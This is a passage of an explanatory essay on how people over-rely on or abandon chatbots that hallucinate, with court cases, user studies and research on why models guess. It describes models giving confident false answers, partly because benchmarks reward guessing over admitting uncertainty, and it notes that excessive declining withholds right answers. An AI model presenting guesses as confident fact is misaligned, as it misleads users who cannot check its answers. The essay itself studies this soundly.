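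Finer distinctions have held up less well. In 2024, models invented package names more often for JavaScript than for Python. All five newer models invent them more often for Python, so a programmer who had learned to be more careful with JavaScript would now be more careful with the wrong language. Rules about products are just as unreliable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the fewest packages of the five models in Churilov's test but also invented more than half of its academic references. Ines shouldn't assume that a chatbot is good at leases because it has become good at pianos, or that it is still bad at leases because it used to be.

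### What could bring a user back

Ines may see AI answers about leases without asking for them, in the summaries above her search results. If she also reads the pages underneath, she can check whether the summary was right. But the summary may come from a weaker model than the one she would use, and a ridiculous summary, like the one about the bees, could put her off all of them.

A new version could also prompt Ines to try again. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a person who must repeatedly accept or reject uncertain opportunities. Each acceptance makes the person better informed, while a rejection returns their knowledge to a baseline. Similarly, the longer someone avoids a chatbot, the less their past experience applies to the current version. Ines therefore has good reason to give old errors less weight, but not to assume that a new version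 is better at what she needs. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model scored only two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding index and no higher on a general one.

She won't learn much from a short trial either. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly, and one that is right 85% of the time has a 20% chance. A perfect score should therefore make her more confident, but it doesn't rule out the worse chatbot. She can safely collect more evidence by asking the chatbot the same questions she takes to the pharmacist and comparing the answers, as long as she acts on the pharmacist's. This takes only a few minutes.

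Other people's reports take even less effort to use, but the people who write them have reasons to be selective. Journalists report failures rather than correct answers, and developers publicise improvements. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* describes a test by OpenAI on detailed questions about finance, medicine and law, in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant. If the older model had made errors in 10% of its answers, the newer one would make them in about 3%, and if the older figure was 30%, the newer one would be nearly 10%. An error rate of 3% would justify relying on the chatbot in the lease example, but a rate of nearly 10% would leave the user with little margin.

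Restricted use can also expand without any change in trust. Ines asks about what she can check, so if she becomes able to check more, she can ask more under her own rule. The most obvious way to make more answers checkable is to cite sources. If an answer about notice periods links to the relevant law, she can check it there, provided she can use the link. In the voting test, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

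A programmer can run tests to check whether code gives the expected results. They can also search a registry to see whether a package exists, but an attacker may have registered an invented name and put malware there. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names acquired a real package within six months. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof, so a reader doesn't need to trust the model or their own grasp of the argument. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

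Few of Ines's questions can be checked like this. She can look up a notice period, but no test will show whether she should sign a lease with a rent review clause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, chatbots improve fastest in the subjects where users can most easily notice the improvement. A programmer may then loosen their restrictions within weeks of a new release. Ines could go on for years without asking the chatbot for advice about her lease, and it would be harder to say whether she was wrong.

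## Are developers and organisations responsible for misuse and disuse?

Ines decides what to ask a chatbot and which answers to believe, but other people decided how readily it would guess and left her to catch its mistakes. Decisions like theirs fall under the 1997 category of abuse, in which the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. According to *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a summary of the article by Parasuraman and Riley, automation moves human error from the operator to the designer rather than removing it. For example, when the sensor that detects weight on an aircraft's wheels fails, the system blocks the pilot.

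A chatbot writes fluent answers, and as a by-product the user gets the job of checking whether they are true. This can be a sensible division of labour, as it is between a writer and an editor. It becomes abuse if the people who deploy the chatbot leave users to catch errors without considering whether those users have the means, the time or any reason to do so. Uncaught errors alone don't prove abuse, because every system makes some.

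*Automation*, a chapter of a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives an idea of what due regard involves in aviation. Under the standard, designers should use automation to support people, not merely because the technology exists, and they must make its failures "unambiguously obvious to the user". Chatbots can't easily meet that requirement, because hallucinations look like right answers. But most wrong answers from a chatbot are less dangerous than a fault in an aviation system, so falling short of the standard isn't enough to make a chatbot an abuse of automation.

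### Summaries that appear unasked

Google's AI Overviews appear above search results whether or not users want them. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google liable for false statements in the overviews. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling and report that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves".

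A German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. The claims did not appear in the search results below the summaries, and the court noted that only Google could correct the summaries, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) reports that the judges also found that nothing told readers the content might be unreliable. Google said that it invests heavily in the quality of the summaries and would review the decision, which was not yet final.

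The case concerned damage to reputation, so the court was protecting the subjects of the false statements, who can't protect themselves by reading carefully. It doesn't follow that Google would owe Ines anything if she believed a false summary about notice periods. She could check it by opening the links below, but she didn't choose to consult a language model, and a confidently worded summary gives her little reason to look further. Showing her the summary unasked is a borderline case of abuse. An absurd summary can cause disuse as well as misuse.

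### A chatbot as an official channel

The case for calling a deployment abuse is stronger when a chatbot answers on an organisation's behalf. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

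In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, on a page the chatbot's answer linked to. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt could have checked the page with one click, but would then have found two contradictory statements from the same company. Moffatt had also phoned an Air Canada employee about the size of the discount,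 and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule.

Rivers found that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline's conduct comes close to the 1997 definition of abuse, because it gave a customer-service task to a machine and then argued that the customer should have caught its mistake. The wrong answer may not have been a hallucination, though. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have written the answer in advance.

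In a more recent German case, a consumer association sued the company that runs a medical practice's website over the site's chatbot (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). According to the law firm MME (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May 2026 that a company bears the risk of its chatbot's hallucinations under unfair competition law, even if it trained the chatbot only on accurate data. The court allowed an appeal, and the ruling was not final in June.

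The Hamm court's rule goes further than the idea of abuse, because a company could give full regard to its patients and still be liable. The rule gives companies a reason to prevent errors instead of only warning about them. It could also lead them to withdraw a useful chatbot or have it decline questions it would usually get right, which would leave patients with no good fallback worse off.

Courts expect professionals to do more checking. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for citing invented cases, treating this as a failure of professional verification. A lawyer has a duty to look up a case and the tools to do it, whereas an airline's customer has no such duty and may not know there is anything to look up.

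### Notices that tell users to verify

OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users to verify important information and to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". It also warns that the model may sound confident when it is wrong. This advice shows some regard for users. OpenAI also gives them some means of checking answers, since ChatGPT can search the web and cite what it finds.

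But Ines already knows which questions are important to her, and a general notice doesn't help her identify the answers that are likely to be wrong. She can follow its advice where she has a document to check against, such as her lease, but perhaps not elsewhere. A notice can therefore be a reasonable part of a deployment that gives users a practical way to check answers, but it can't excuse one that doesn't.

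### Can people simply leave?

The driver of train T-111 was not allowed to switch to manual control, but Ines can close a chatbot whenever she likes. Most people who use chatbots choose to, many pay nothing for them, and they can get information elsewhere. Under the FAA's standard, too, users should make the final decision about whether to use automation. If a person knows a tool is fallible and uses it anyway, it seems odd to say the designer has abused them.

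This is a good argument about general-purpose chatbots. It is weaker for search summaries, which people don't request, and for a company's chatbot when the chatbot is the only quick way to reach the company. Workers may also have little choice, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that organisations can encourage overreliance by treating AI systems as authoritative.

Being free to stop using a chatbot protects only users who notice its errors, because the others have no reason to stop. "Abuse" is a poor description of most chatbot use, since most of it is freely chosen, but developers are still responsible for errors that users can't see and only developers can make less common.

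### Why chatbots guess

Some of those errors result from how developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages of training favour confident guesses. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

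error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the model would misclassify statements if half were valid and half were errors. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training text. For statements about birthdays, V/E is very small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is normally small after this stage. A model that would misjudge 10% of statements about birthdays therefore makes errors in at least about 20% of those it writes. The researchers also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

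A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, and developers could teach it to do so in the second stage of training. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

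Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions about leases. One declines to answer the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets six right. The guessing model scores higher on the test, 76 to 70, but gives 24 false answers. With the values from the earlier lease example, the model that declines would be worth 8.2 per question to Ines, because she would use her fallback whenever it declined. If she relied on the guessing model without checking, she would lose 2 per question.

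A test could discourage guessing by deducting k points for each wrong answer. A model would then score best by answering only if its chance of being right exceeded

k / (1 + k)

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for declining, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure if a wrong answer loses three points. If wrong answers lose nothing, it should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the best-known tests treat uncertainty, because adding a few special tests for hallucinations would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. The deduction can also be too large, since a model that declines too often withholds right answers from people who can't get them elsewhere.

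Developers have made some changes that reduce errors. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's search tools are now on by default and that newer models made fewer factual errors in its own comparison. The gap between the Gemma and Claude models on obscure facts suggests that guessing is also partly a design choice. But none of this shows that the most influential tests have stopped rewarding guessing.

### Explanations and sources

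Developers can also change what appears with an answer. The test of any such remedy is its effect on both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured both misuse and disuse. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from "Theta", a fictional language model that gave wrong answers half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves, and they were not told whether their own answers were right.

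The last column of this table applies their behaviour to a chatbot that is right 85% of the time:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 60% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 69% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 67% |
| Both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 71% |

Removing explanations would reduce misuse a little but increase disuse, since participants rejected about a third of the correct answers that had no explanation or sources. Providing sources reduced both misuse and disuse.

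The best choice depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm comes from accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If both mistakes are equally harmful and the chatbot is right 85% of the time, explanations and sources together work best. In the lease example, accepting a wrong answer does much more harm, so sources alone would do slightly better.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants may have accepted Theta's wrong answers because they already believed them. The sources were also real and relevant, which a chatbot's sources may not be.

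Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source to check an answer. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had sources but opened none. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, and even they were usually wrong. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, and 29 reported rejecting answers because they had no links. A chatbot that cites sources for only some of its right answers could therefore cause disuse by leading users to reject the others.

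Contradictions also make people more cautious. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. Developers could highlight contradictions for users, but improved models may contradict themselves less often, which would deprive users of one of the few visible signs of an error.

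Asking the chatbot to reconsider didn't help much either. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking why ChatGPT's answer might be wrong. They changed their own answers in only three of 47 attempts, though they often became more confident.

### When a chatbot asks questions first

Some improvements to chatbots may make people check less. Letting a chatbot interview the user improved its accuracy in the experiment with Fitbit users. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how such questions affect users. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a requirement stated in the instructions,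 such as a budget limit.

Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault if it concerned part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. Their general trust in the chatbot was no higher, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect.

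Most of the 180 people had said they always or often compare options and check details when using AI. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. They could have found the factual error by comparing the answer with its source. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from the main experiment because so few people caught them.

### Expressed uncertainty

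A model can also indicate how sure it is. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* notes that only some ways of expressing uncertainty have helped people rely on AI appropriately.

Expressed uncertainty helps with both mistakes only if it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right about leases 85% of the time and expresses doubt about 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 205 come with doubt and 795 without, and about 96% of the answers without doubt are right. If Ines relied on those and used her fallback for the others, she would get about 7.3 per question from the chatbot. In the earlier example, she got 6.8 by catching 80% of the errors herself, and 4 by avoiding the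 chatbot.

If the chatbot expressed doubt about every answer, she couldn't tell which ones were more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models can't yet express uncertainty reliably. Confident errors also did lasting damage in the betting game. But Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

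### General warnings and descriptions of failure

General warnings are easy to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

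A warning that did work could still do harm. Suppose it made Ines reject 100 more answers about leases, regardless of whether they were right. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time, she would lose 6 on each of 85 right answers and save 44 on each of 15 wrong ones, for a net gain of 150. If it is right 95% of the time, she would lose 350 overall. Reducing reliance on all answers helps people using an inaccurate chatbot, but it leads to disuse as the chatbot improves.

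Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people verify errors and rely on AI appropriately in three domains. With such a description, people can focus on checking the answers most likely to be wrong and accept the rest. The evidence is still limited, and developers first have to find out where their systems fail.

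### What carries over from 1997

Parasuraman and Riley recommended that designers consider base rates when setting alarm thresholds, give operators clear feedback, teach them when to rely on automation, and define the operators' role by what people can and should do. Organisations that run their own chatbots can apply the advice about roles most directly. An airline, for example, has the authoritative text of its own policy, so it can have the chatbot quote it. It can also correct any contradictions on its website and honour what the chatbot promises, so that customers don't have to check the chatbot's answers themselves.

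A chatbot's threshold is the level of confidence the model must reach before it answers, and developers can set it according to how often the model is wrong on each kind of question. But one threshold can't suit both Ines, who can ring a pharmacist about her mother's tablets, and someone with nobody to ask. Parasuraman and Riley suggested "likelihood alarms", which indicate different degrees of danger and which users may trust more than a simple on-off alarm. A chatbot that reliably indicated its confidence could work in a similar way, and each user could then decide how much risk to accept.

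Feedback is the hardest part to reproduce, because users get none on the errors they don't notice. Companies can correct a chatbot once they learn of an error, as Air Canada said it would after Moffatt complained, but customers who have already acted on the same answer won't benefit unless the company contacts them.

Teaching people when to rely on a chatbot is more practical. The FAA's standard recommends training that shows users how reliable a system is under specific conditions. Few people will take a course before using a chatbot, but developers could show a short description of its weaknesses when someone asks about a subject where it often fails. They would have to update the description with each model, because weaknesses can shift, as they did between JavaScript and Python. The description could also cover where the chatbot is accurate, which general warnings leave out. Ines would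 need to know that before asking about her lease again.
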